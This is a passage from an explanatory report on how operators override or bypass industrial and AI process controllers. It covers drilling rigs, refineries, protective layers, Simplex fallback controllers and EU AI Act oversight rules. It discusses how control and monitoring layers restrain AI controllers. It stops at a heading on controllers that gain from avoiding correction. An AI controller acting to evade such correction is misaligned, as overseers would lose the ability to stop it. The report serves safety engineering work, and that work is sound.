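| Narrowing the controller's limits | the operator, except at a few sites | a changed limit, while the controller still counts as "on" |
| Refusing a recommendation | the operator | none, unless the software logs unused advice |
| Leaving a function unused | the crew | often none |
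| Bypassing a protective function | the operator, with authorisation | an entry in a bypass log |

Operators on most sites have the final say over an advanced controller, according to *Switching off*, an article by Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field. Most plants also let them change its limits. Plants log manual interventions in databases, but *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies rarely analyse them. One gas producer recorded the data in a way that made it hard to work out what operators had been doing.

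### What drilling crews override

The best account of overrides on rigs comes from the Norwegian interviews by Ottermo and colleagues, which predate most AI deployments in drilling. Several machines lift, carry and screw together pipe on a drill floor, and an anti-collision system uses position sensors to stop them before they hit one another. Crews override the system when a sensor fails, because otherwise the machines may not move. They also override it when its limits are so strict that it stops machines that have room to pass. Replacing the sensor solves the first problem, but the second will recur until somebody changes the limits.

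Some overrides happen because two systems have conflicting requirements. Automated drilling control requires an empty drill floor, but wired pipe (drill pipe with a built-in data cable) requires people on it. A crew that uses both has to work outside the conditions set for the automation, and must first do a safe job analysis, which is a structured review of the hazards. The same applies to a crew that keeps working while it waits for a repair.

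Crews avoid some functions altogether because these tend to cause stoppages and error messages. Companies often regard this as improper use, and people rarely or never report it, although it can remove a barrier built into the software. Companies usually do report overrides of anti-collision systems. One possible reason is that a failed sensor is a definite fault that the crew can write down, unlike a function that keeps interrupting the work.

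Automation can also feel wrong when it is working correctly. One system limits how fast a crew can pull pipe out of a well, to protect the pressure in the well. It repeatedly applies and removes this limit, which the driller can feel as jerks in the pipe. Some operators accept this, while others would rather have complete control. A driller who takes over to stop the jerks also loses the protection of the speed limit.

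Crews sometimes run without automation by accident. Technicians disable a function for maintenance, and the operator forgets to switch it back on. The crew may then take a risk, believing that the system will step in. In a case of the opposite mistake, one crew found that its mud bucket, a device that catches mud as pipe joints come apart, was behaving oddly, and the rig's data recorder showed that a function was active when it should have been off.

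Some interviewees wanted their systems to count how often people correct the automation by hand before anyone detects a deviation. Some companies currently pass this information on only by word of mouth. Ottermo and colleagues also repeat a warning from an earlier study that people may underreport cases in which they take over and recover the situation, so records may leave out successful overrides in particular.

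### How often plants switch controllers off

There are more figures for process plants, but most are old and concern conventional control. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* cites a 2015 estimate that 30% of the basic loops in a typical plant run in manual, another 30% make the process more variable, and only 25% improve it. Operators help when they switch off a loop that is making the process worse.

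Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) reports that predictive controllers had an average uptime of 86% in a survey by Shell and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. In a plant that runs all year, that would mean 51 and 84 days without the controller. It also reports that 25% of controllers fail within months, and that 40% fail within about three years for lack of support and monitoring. These failure rates are hard to reconcile with the uptimes unless "fail" includes controllers that still run but achieve little, or unless sites keep bringing failed ones back. The article leads up to a second part about a software product for maintaining such controllers, so its authors had a reason to stress the failures.

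Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* gives a much lower figure, crediting the consultancy McKinsey with the finding that some industrial companies have fewer than 10% of their advanced controllers active or properly optimised. The figure applies only to some companies, and a controller can be on without being properly optimised.

The Chemical Engineer's *Making APC Work* observes that managers often judge a controller by its uptime, but uptime does not show whether operators have clamped the controller by narrowing the limits it works within. Boder was once called to a refinery where the optimiser for a large unit had been off for some time. Over the years, operators had narrowed most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had almost no freedom left. If operators cut the permitted ranges of two variables to a fifth each, the controller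 keeps only 4% of its options (20% of 20%), while its uptime is still 100%.

Operators can waste energy by holding a controller within limits that seem prudent. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* describes a metal-recovery furnace whose operators set overly conservative temperature limits, which wasted heat that could have made the furnace more efficient.

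### The reasons operators give

Many of the reasons Boder's article gives for operators switching off a controller are faults in the controller. Its model may leave out a limit that operators watch closely, or may no longer match the plant because the feed rate has changed. The controller may also work well in one operating range and badly in another. Switching it off in these cases is reasonable, at least until an engineer has corrected it.

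Operators also switch off controllers for reasons related to their training and workload. Someone who was on leave during the training may come back to an unfamiliar controller, which Boder considers a legitimate reason to switch it off. When part of a large controller isn't working properly, operators tend to switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the problem. Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves.

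People also switch off controllers for reasons unrelated to performance. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* describes how people sometimes unfairly blame a controller for an incident and disable it, and then everyone forgets that it exists. In Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*, a podcast guest recalls a few companies that switched controllers off for a week at a time because they worried that operators were losing their skills. Some of a controller's downtime may therefore be useful practice for operators.

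These explanations all come from specialists' experience, with no count of how often each applies, so they don't show whether bad models or missed training causes more of the lost time.

Engineers disagree about how much freedom operators should have. A few sites lock most of the limits, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. Boder sees an advantage in this, because engineers have to deal with a controller that is plainly off, whereas a clamped one can go unnoticed for years. But locking the limits also prevents small corrections, so an operator who wants the column two degrees cooler may have to choose between accepting the controller's temperature and giving up automatic control.

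### Overrides of learned controllers

For AI control there are very few counts beyond the zero takeovers in Guyana and Yokkaichi. The one substantial override rate comes from factories that make polymer parts for cars. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe controllers that their company, Liveline Technologies, trains by reinforcement learning on a learned simulation of each process. Several candidate policies compete, and the one with the highest score goes forward:

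score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process capability − 0.5 × departure from operators' usual setpoints

In a six-month trial at one plant, the company removed the term meant to make operators more likely to accept a policy. Operators then overrode 23% of the policies, even though all of them had met the thresholds for accuracy and process capability (how comfortably the product stays within its specification). A conventional PID controller runs in parallel and takes over after an override.

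The trial covered only 15 policies. Three overridden policies would be 20% and four would be 27%, so the 23% figure must measure something else or be wrong.

Gu and colleagues conclude that a controller's score must account for operators' trust. That may be right, but they do not report whether the overridden policies would have made better or worse parts than the operators did. The operators may have been wary of an unfamiliar but good policy, or they may have noticed a problem that the thresholds did not cover.

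Avoiding overrides this way can also lead a company to choose a technically worse policy. Suppose policy A scores 0.9 for reward and 0.9 for capability but departs from the usual setpoints by 0.4. Its total is 0.27 + 0.18 − 0.20 = 0.25. Policy B scores only 0.7 on both measures but departs by 0.1, for a total of 0.21 + 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.30. The company would install B because it is closer to what operators already do, even though it scores lower on both technical measures. If overrides then fell, that would not mean control had improved.

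### How industry manages bypasses

The rules for bypassing a safety function are much stricter than those for switching off an optimiser. IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, explains that the second edition added two requirements for bypasses during repair or testing. The company must set a maximum bypass time and provide compensating measures that keep the process safe during the bypass. The standard, as quoted by Instrumentation Tools, a website for instrument engineers, also requires authorisation and a visible indication for every bypass, and a log of bypass status.

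Suppose the sensor behind a tank's high-level trip seems to have failed and the trip keeps stopping the filling pump. A well-run bypass would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator checks another gauge to make sure that the sensor is faulty and the tank is not really full.
2. An authorised person reviews the risk and approves the bypass for a fixed time.
3. Someone watches the other gauge throughout, ready to stop the pump.
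4. The control room displays the bypass, and the log records when it began and who approved it.
5. After the repair, a technician tests the trip, removes the bypass and closes the entry in the log.

The first step is the most important, because a trip that works properly also stops the pump.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the time limit matters. Suppose the tank would overflow once every ten years on average without the trip, and the trip fails to prevent this one time in 100. With the trip in service, the tank overflows once every 1,000 years on average, so less than four days of bypass carry as much risk as a year with the trip in service. If the person watching the gauge would catch nine in ten overfills, the bypass could last about five weeks for the same risk.

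Companies also control who can create a bypass. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from an American process safety organisation, recommends locks on the valves that isolate safety devices and passwords for programmable devices. It also suggests installing duplicate devices, so that technicians can repair one without disabling the whole function.

Under the US offshore rules in eCFR's *General platform operations*, crews may take a safety device out of service only for start-up, maintenance or testing, not because a trip is interfering with production. They may bypass only as many devices as necessary, and must flag each one and monitor its function until it is back in service. On computer-based systems, the people monitoring must be able to cancel the bypass and shut in production. Crews need the regulator's approval to bypass emergency systems, such as fire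 or gas detection, for a start-up.

Norway's rules are less detailed. Havtil's *Safety systems* requires companies to decide on compensating measures in advance and put them in place as quickly as possible. These measures may include limiting activity or shutting down completely. The relevant staff must know the status of every safety system at all times, which would also help catch functions that someone forgot to switch back on.

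The law can also require an override. *General Safety Measures*, part of a set of UK workplace regulations, requires a manual way to shut down automatic equipment that departs from its intended conditions. Competent employees must operate the manual shutdown, and it must not compromise safety. Together, these rules make it easier to stop a process than to keep it running without protection, which is sensible only where stopping leads to a safe state.

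Some functions fall between ordinary control and formal protection. BFPA's *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a safety card, tells workers to obtain authorisation before overriding any safety-critical control, including guards, interlocks and alarms. An anti-collision system on a drill floor would probably qualify, but the Norwegian interviews suggest that crews do not always treat functions built into drilling software this way.

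### Rescue or lost protection?

An override can help when the controller is wrong, as it was on Mærsk Gallant when it followed a failed sensor. But people can also dismiss a correct warning, as the team on Deepsea Bollsta did with readings that pointed to gas. In both cases, people had to judge whether to trust the instruments.

The outcome of an override rarely shows whether it was justified. Suppose crews override an anti-collision system 200 times. In 150 cases a sensor has failed, and in the other 50 the system is working properly. If the only collision follows one of those 50, then 199 of the 200 overrides end harmlessly, even though 50 of the 200 removed a working protection.

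Better evidence would come from comparing the operator's judgement with facts established independently:

| Evidence | Points to a rescue | Points to lost protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the sensor | it was faulty | it was sound |
| A separate measurement | it supports the operator | it supports the automation |
| Replay of what the automation would have done | the process would have crossed a limit | the process would have stayed within its limits |
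| Duration of the override | it ended with the repair | it continued after the repair |

A replay is only as accurate as the simulator, which may not model the fault that worried the operator. A short note of the operator's reason, written at the time, would help capture what the simulator leaves out. Engineers would also need to know how long the automation had been running and how often people left it alone when it was wrong, since studying only the overrides would miss those cases.

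Amazu and colleagues show that software can collect some of this without distracting operators. In their study, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails, and the participant has to switch a nitrogen valve to manual and adjust it. The software logged how long this took, when the participant made the last adjustment and what happened to the tank, on a scale from safe to implosion. The researchers knew that taking over was right because they had caused the fault, but in a working plant someone would have to establish that separately.

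### A bad design or a bad crew?

Comparing overrides across crews can show where to look for the cause. Suppose four crews each drill 250 lengths of pipe with the same automated function. If they override it 10, 11, 9 and 10 times, the function is probably the problem, since four crews are unlikely to share the same bad habit by chance. If the counts are 2, 1, 3 and 34, the last crew is worth investigating, since it may have missed the training or drilled the most difficult part of the well.

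Much of the evidence from rigs and plants fits the first pattern. Any crew would have trouble with limits that are too strict, models that lack a constraint, and systems that need opposite conditions on the drill floor. Frequent false stops also make crews more likely to override a justified one. If 49 of a function's 50 stops are false, a driller who overrides all 50 would be right 98% of the time, but the one wrong override may lead to a collision.

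Ottermo and colleagues list a lack of confidence in automated systems as a cause of unnecessary user errors. They recommend that companies build trust and involve users more in development. Involving users is the safer recommendation because it can reveal a faulty function. Persuading crews to trust a function before anyone has checked it could stop them from overriding it when they should.

Companies that treat every override as misuse make faults in the automation harder to find. A driller who expects blame has a reason to avoid a faulty function without reporting it, and the engineers who could fix it then don't learn about the fault.

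## What stops a controller when the operator does not?

An override works only if somebody notices the problem in time, so plants and rigs surround their controllers with protective layers, most of which act automatically. Engineers designed these layers for conventional automation, but they can also restrain an AI program. They respond to its commands and to the state of the process, so nobody has to understand how the program reached its decision.

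### From output limits to relief valves

Take a cooled reactor with a setpoint of 80 °C, and suppose that the reaction becomes uncontrollable above 110 °C. An AI program moves the cooling valve. The layers around it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Layer | What it does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outputs | keeps the valve at least 20% open and lets it move by at most 5 percentage points a minute | a harmful command within the limits |
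| Checks on inputs | rejects a temperature that jumps 30 degrees in a second or stays frozen for ten minutes | a sensor that drifts slowly |
| Watchdog | takes the valve away from a program that stops responding | a program that sends wrong commands on time |
| Simpler controller | runs the valve with a PID loop instead | a fault in the valve or sensor, which the PID loop also uses |
| Alarm | calls the operator at 90 °C | a busy operator, or an alarm lost among many others |
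| Safety instrumented system | cuts the feed and opens a separate cooling line at 100 °C | a hidden fault in its own equipment, or a hazard its designers left out |
| Mechanical relief | opens a spring-loaded valve at a set pressure | a reaction that makes gas faster than the valve can release it |

Limits on a controller's outputs are easy to add, and ENEOS put fixed rules of this kind around the policy at Yokkaichi. But a limit that stops an abrupt mistake also slows a justified response. At 5 percentage points a minute, the cooling valve needs 12 minutes to go from 40% to fully open. Engineers could limit only how fast the valve closes and let it open at any speed, but too much cooling is also dangerous, because unreacted chemicals build up in a cold reactor and may all react at once when it warms up.

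A common input check compares three sensors and uses the middle reading. With readings of 80, 81 and 95 °C, the controller uses 81 and ignores the outlier. This fails if all three sensors share a fault, such as a calibration based on the same wrong assumption. A learned controller also needs a check on the combination of readings, because each reading can be within its normal range while the combination never occurred in training.

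A watchdog is a timer that the program has to keep resetting, for instance by sending a new number every second. Its time limit has to be longer than a normal round trip, which takes five to seven seconds for Corva's cloud drilling program. A five-second limit would interrupt that program constantly, while a 60-second limit would let the rig run for a minute on old commands.

Mechanical relief needs no software or electricity, so almost nothing that goes wrong in the other layers can disable it. It protects the vessel by letting some of the contents out, ideally to a flare or a catch tank. A well has no real equivalent, because its last resort, the blowout preventer, works only if a person or a control system activates it.

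### A verified controller in reserve

For AI, the most useful layer is often the return to a simpler controller, because the process can keep running. A standard design for this is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It lets engineers use complicated software without proving that the software is correct. The design has three parts:

- **An unverified controller** performs better and runs the process most of the time. In this case it is the AI program.
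- **A verified controller** is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the process within its limits, provided it takes over in time.
- **A decision module**, which engineers also verify, chooses which of the two controls the valve.

The difficulty lies in the words "in time". Suppose an AI program controls the flow into a tank whose level must not exceed 90%. At worst, the level rises by 4 percentage points a minute. The verified controller does only one thing, which is to close the inlet valve, and this takes a minute. The inflow averages half its maximum while the valve closes, so the level rises another 2 points. The verified controller can therefore protect the tank from any level up to 88%. The decision module checks the level every 30 seconds, during which it can rise by 2 points, so:

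highest reading at which the AI may continue = 90 − 2 − 2 = 86%

If a reading is 86% or lower, the level cannot pass 88% before the next check, whatever the AI does, and the verified controller can still take over. If a reading is higher, the verified controller takes over immediately. The level therefore never exceeds 90%. A module that switched control only at a reading of 89% would let the level peak at 91%.

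This proof covers the tank, the valve, the verified controller and the decision module. Engineers do not have to analyse the neural network and can install a new version without repeating the proof. Simplex requires that a proven way back to a safe state still exists after each action, whereas the checkers around language-model agents usually test whether one proposed action looks safe.

The guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true. If the sensor reads too low, the valve sticks or someone connects a second inlet, the level can exceed 90% despite the proof. The safety margin also prevents the AI from using the space between 86% and 90%. If the most profitable level is 87%, the decision module will keep overriding the AI's control of the valve.

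Some processes have no good simple controller to fall back on. At Yokkaichi, returning to ordinary control meant that operators had to adjust the two valves by hand, and operators lose that skill if they don't use it.

Switching from the AI to a standby PID loop can itself disturb the process. A PID loop adds up past errors, and if it keeps doing so while the AI holds the valve at 60% open, its output may drift to 35%. When the loop takes over, the valve would suddenly close by 25 percentage points. Engineers avoid this by making the standby loop track the valve's real position, so that it starts from there.

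### Multiplying the layers

Engineers estimate the protection from several layers by multiplying. Suppose a dangerous demand, meaning a disturbance that would cause an accident if nothing stopped it, arises once in ten years. The operator misses one alarm in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails once in a hundred demands:

accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year. A company with 1,000 such units would still expect one about every ten years.

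The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that the alarm uses the same temperature sensor as the controller, and that the sensor sticks at 80 °C while the reactor heats up. The controller sees no reason to add cooling, and the alarm never sounds. The operator now misses every such event:

accidents per year = 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The figure becomes one accident in 1,000 years, although the operator and the safety system are as reliable as before. If the safety system also relied on that sensor, none of the protections in the calculation would stop the accident, and it would happen once in ten years.

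In a real plant, only some demands come from a failed sensor. If one in five does, the operator misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 28% of all demands. There would then be one accident in about 3,600 years, and sensor failures would cause 71% of accidents.

| Assumption changed | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| alarm shares the sensor, which causes one demand in five | 0.00028 | about 3,600 years |
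| alarm shares the sensor, which causes every demand | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| operator misses half the alarms | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| controller causes a demand every year | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| safety system gets a test every two years instead of every year | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |

The last row reflects how safety systems usually fail. A stuck shutdown valve goes unnoticed until someone needs it or tests it. If such a fault arises once in 50 years and technicians test the valve every year, the fault lasts half a year on average. The valve is then out of action 1% of the time (1/50 × 1/2). Testing every two years would double that figure.

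An AI controller can change several of these numbers at once. Suppose it controls the reactor so well that demands fall to one in 20 years, but the operator, who now has little to do, misses half the alarms. The accident rate is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00025 a year, or one accident in 4,000 years, so the plant is more dangerous than before even though its controller has improved.

The assumption that operators miss only one alarm in ten also depends on their having enough time to respond. If the reactor warms by 2 degrees a minute, it goes from the alarm at 90 °C to the automatic trip at 100 °C in five minutes. Johnsen and Park estimate that people may need ten minutes to respond correctly in a crisis. To give the operator ten minutes, the alarm would have to sound at 80 °C, the reactor's normal temperature. For a reaction this fast, a careful engineer would count on the operator for little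 or no protection and rely on the automatic layers.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Many protective functions work by stopping something, which helps only if the process stays safe once stopped, and a well often doesn't. In the earlier pressure example, an automatic function that only switched off the pumps would start a kick. Shutting the choke completely while the pumps were still running could raise the pressure enough to crack the rock. A safe stop has to coordinate the pumps and the choke. Even then, broken rock can settle around the motionless pipe and trap it.

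The order of events also matters in furnaces. In an ethylene furnace, gas flows through steel tubes above burners and carries the heat away. If the feed stops while the burners stay lit, the tubes can overheat. Cutting the fuel avoids that, but tubes that cool too fast can crack as the steel shrinks around the hard carbon inside. Operators must clear any unburnt gas from the firebox before relighting it. Every unnecessary shutdown requires another restart, and the explosion at Monaca happened while Shell was returning a furnace to service.

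The safe action can also depend on what has failed. More cooling helps if a reactor's feed valve sticks open, but if the cooling water fails, the operators have to stop the feed. One "stop" command for the whole plant cannot handle both cases, so engineers give each piece of equipment its own safe position and place in the shutdown sequence.

### Holding the well while the driller catches up

Rodica Mihai and her colleagues at NORCE propose an option between shutting down and handing full control to the driller. Havtil describes their method, Safe Mode Management, as a way to handle the change from autonomous to manual control. The system moves to a temporary safe state, which gives the operator time to assess the situation and lowers the risk of a hasty mistake.

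In the pressure example, a temporary safe state could mean lifting the bit off the bottom, keeping the pumps steady and holding the pressure at 5,600 psi. The driller would then not have to diagnose the fault and control the well at the same time.

The benefit depends on when the safe state begins. In the earlier example of a gas influx, the automation handed over only at its pressure limit, when it could no longer raise the pressure to hold the well. If it had stopped the influx after one minute, while the choke could still raise the pressure enough, the well would have contained about two barrels of gas instead of 21 while the driller who had lost track spent five minutes working out the cause. The safe state would still be temporary, because gas already in the well can rise and expand.

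Holding a well steady also requires a reliable measurement. A safe mode that kept following the failed sensor on Mærsk Gallant would have repeated the automatic valve's error. Freezing the valve at its last good position could have been safer, as long as the flow through it did not change. Designers therefore need more than one safe state and a way to choose between them when the data may be unreliable.

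NORCE's article uses three hypothetical accident scenarios, which Havtil summarises. None of them describes a real event.

1. An autonomous drilling system makes decisions from uncertain data. The drillers have too little insight into what it is doing to intervene in time.
2. An AI system runs managed pressure drilling while an operator supervises. The operator loses track of the situation because the basis for the system's decisions is not visible enough.
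3. A planning tool based on a language model produces a plan with errors. People who do not understand the model's limitations use the plan wrongly.

A temporary safe state could help in the first two scenarios if something triggers it. The system would have to detect that its data were too uncertain or that a well was no longer behaving as predicted. In the third, the plan is wrong before drilling starts. If it overstates the pressure at which the rock cracks, the controller may keep the well within the wrong limits and never enter a safe state. Only an independent check of the plan, or a measurement of the rock's strength, would reveal the error.

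Mihai also expects trouble when systems come from different suppliers, because two programs with different data and models may judge the same situation differently. She asks how software could detect and flag the disagreement automatically. She would tailor displays to the user, since showing everyone everything would make the picture harder to follow. People running the operation need to see the system's actions and how uncertain it is, while those in more supervisory roles need to understand its limitations.

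Havtil's account describes the aim and method of Safe Mode Management but gives no results from a working rig. One test would be to give drillers the same simulated faults with and without Safe Mode Management and compare how much gas enters the well.

### Separate control and safety

IEC 61511, the standard behind the bypass rules, also addresses the shared-sensor problem. Unless a company builds its ordinary control system to the same safety standard, the control and safety systems must be separate and independent enough that a control fault cannot compromise safety. This separation must cover valves as well as computers, because a shared valve that sticks open can start a dangerous event and prevent the safety system from stopping it.

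The standard also bars companies from claiming that a protective function in the ordinary control system reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. Even if a supplier shows that an AI alarm in that system catches 99 of 100 dangerous events, the company must calculate as though it misses one in ten. A company can therefore introduce an AI controller without certifying it as a safety system, but must get most of its protection elsewhere.

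Norway's offshore rules set no separate technical specifications for AI. Slides from Havtil, the regulator, describe the rules as performance-based, technology-neutral and built on risk management, so companies choose the solution and have to show that it is safe. Havtil made "Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor" its main issue for 2025. Its principles for safe and responsible AI include good data, technical documentation, logging, and human oversight and control. This approach can cover a new kind of controller without a change in the law, but it also leaves companies to decide how much evidence is enough, at least until Havtil audits them.

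One such audit, which shows what the regulator may look for, covered conventional automated drilling control on Askepott, a rig working for Equinor. The companies relied on the crew as a protective layer. According to Havtil (2022), the crew was supposed to monitor the system and step in as required, but in several cases the system did not present information in a way that let them intervene effectively if the automation failed. The audit identified seven nonconformities, including problems with the screens, the alarms, the risk assessment and the qualification of the technology.

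### Advice from the security agencies

In December 2025, American and Australian agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers safety as well as hacking.

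The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they may invent plausible but false information. It reports that they are used mostly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and that predictive machine learning is used closer to the equipment.

People can still disagree about whether agents that try to recover a plant from a fault are making control decisions or safety decisions. If such an agent starts a spare pump while a separate safety system is ready to act, its developers could call this a control decision. But if the plant's safety case relies on the agent to start the pump, the agent is making a safety decision, even if its developers call it control.

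For other kinds of AI, the agencies recommend several of the layers described above. They advise companies to define safe operating limits, set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and make sure that every AI-enabled process can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and buyers should ask suppliers for the ability to switch AI features off.

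The guidance also encourages companies to send data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This suits a program that only gives advice, but a cloud program that writes drilling setpoints needs a route back to the rig, which an intruder might also use.

Companies should also compare a detector's false alarm rate with how often real faults occur. Suppose a detector checks a plant every hour and a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours. The detector catches nine faults in ten and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. Over 10,000 hours it would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real, which makes it a poor basis for a protective layer.

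The agencies advise companies to limit active AI control without a person in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Their remedies include training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. Staff can't use their own senses when a platform is unmanned or run from a remote control room, because nobody is close enough to hear a pump or feel it vibrate.

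### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act is binding, but its oversight duties apply only to systems that the law classifies as high-risk. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". For a well or furnace, this is more demanding than cutting the power to the AI's computer, because somebody has to define the safe state and make sure the equipment can reach it.

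*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the deadline for critical infrastructure and other stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI embedded in regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) reports that AI requirements for machinery will come mainly through the EU's machinery law.

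The duties generally do not apply to systems in use before the deadline unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). A company that periodically retrains a controller would have to decide whether a new version counts as a significant design change.

The critical infrastructure category covers only part of this industry. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include the production, refining and treatment of natural gas but exclude the oil sector. They apply the category only if a member state has formally designated the operator as critical and the AI is a safety component. The guidelines are not binding. In *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of 2026.

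The July amendment changed the definition of a safety component. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation do not have one. But under the amended articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

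Applied to systems like those in earlier sections, and supposing that all of them operated in the EU, the draft and the amended law suggest the following:

| System | Likely position under the critical infrastructure rules |
|---|---|
| AI that steers an oil well | outside, because the category excludes oil |
| AI that controls a column in a butadiene plant | outside, because the category does not cover chemical production |
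| AI that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline, with independent safety systems | outside, by the Commission's own example |
| AI that saves steam at a designated gas treatment plant | outside if it only optimises, inside if its failure would endanger people |
| AI that stops that gas plant when it detects danger | inside |

The fourth row is the hardest to judge. An AI that adjusts steam and amine flows has an economic purpose, but a bad setting might push the plant towards a dangerous condition. Under the draft guidelines, companies should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A reliable safety instrumented system could therefore help take the controller out of the high-risk category, which would also remove the duty to provide trained overseers. This makes sense if the safety system covers every serious hazard, but the one at Monaca had no protection against the backflow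 that caused the explosion.

### Where the rules count on a capable person

Under the EU rules, even the choice of which systems need oversight relies on people. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI that warns an electricity control centre about coming outages. The Commission does not consider it high-risk, partly because an operator decides what to do and a false warning causes no outage. But the system could also miss a real problem, and operators who have come to depend on its warnings may take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong.

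Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency to rely too much on a system. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since people are poor judges of how well they are following an automated process. Article 26 is more practical because it also requires training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how quickly an overseer must respond or what share of errors they must catch. Yet the layer calculation depends on those figures, and accidents become five times as frequent if the overseer misses five alarms in ten instead of one.

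Companies could measure this in a simulator. If operators missed half of all alarms, they would have about a one in 1,000 chance of catching ten in a row, so a perfect score would be strong evidence against a miss rate that high. It would be weaker evidence against a miss rate of two in ten, which would still produce a perfect score about 11% of the time. Companies would also have to run the tests unannounced during long periods of normal operation, because an operator who expects an alarm is not working under the conditions the calculation assumes.

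## How can a goal-directed controller stay correctable when its actions cannot be undone?

An operator who catches every alarm can still be too late. To correct a controller after it has acted, people or automatic systems have to meet a timing condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the change becomes irreversible

Acting includes the time the equipment takes to move and the process takes to respond.

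Plant engineers use a similar measure. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from the association behind the alarm guideline, describes it as the period between a failure and the resulting hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate how much time remains after an alarm:

time available = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

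Akintoye and Harrow simulated a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. In one scenario, a refrigerant valve closes and the gas leaving a compressor heats up from the alarm setting of 80 °C towards the limit of 120 °C. If the gas warmed by 8 degrees a minute, the operator would have five minutes to respond. A guideline recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a safety layer. All the scenarios they reported left much less time than that, so they concluded that these alarms could not count as a safety layer.

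If only about ten seconds remain, an automatic function has to respond, according to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*. A common rule of thumb is that the function should take no more than half the available time. Dearden (2022) calculates in *Specifying SIF Response Time* that this margin lets the response slow by about 7% a year for ten years as valves stick and sensors foul.

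These methods measure the time until an accident, but the last chance to prevent it may come much earlier. Suppose a reactor's cooling system can handle at most 300 kg of unreacted chemical. The vessel holds 100 kg of it when a controller starts adding 20 kg a minute too much. After ten minutes nobody can prevent a runaway reaction, even if the temperature takes another half hour to become dangerous.

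The table applies the condition to this reactor, a well and a reservoir, with invented times:

| Controller's mistake | Time until irreversible | Time to detect | Time to decide and act | Can a person correct it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds too much chemical to a reactor | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | yes, with 4 minutes to spare |
| closes a choke while the pumps run, so the pressure nears the point where the rock cracks | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 minute | no, but an automatic function might |
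| injects water in the wrong place | 18 months | 3 years | 2 months | no |

In the well, people have too little time to act. On the Deepsea Bollsta rig, even an instant reaction would have come too late, because the blowout preventer took about 45 seconds to close. In the reservoir, people have plenty of time to act but find out too late that a plan is bad, because it can look better than a good one for years.

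### Correcting an action before it happens

If the condition fails, people have to correct the action before the controller carries it out. They can require approval, impose a delay or forbid certain actions.

Human approval suits decisions that are rare or slow, such as a new injection plan. It would also be practical for many geosteering changes, because the bit moves only a few inches while the software computes a change. But the person approving needs information that does not come from the controller. Otherwise, the same false measurement can lead the controller to propose a bad action and the person to approve it.

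With a delay, the controller announces an action and carries it out after a fixed time unless someone objects. Postponing a change in injection by a week would do little harm. But silence counts as consent, so if the operator isn't paying attention, the controller runs unsupervised. A delay is also dangerous if the process gets worse in the meantime, as an overheating reactor does.

A ban on specific actions does not depend on anyone paying attention, and engineers can enforce it through the protective layers described earlier. But they have to identify the dangerous actions in advance, and some actions are dangerous only in combination. For example, a rule that limits each increase in injection rate to 5% still allows the rate to double after 15 increases, so the rule also has to limit the total change.

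### When avoiding correction pays
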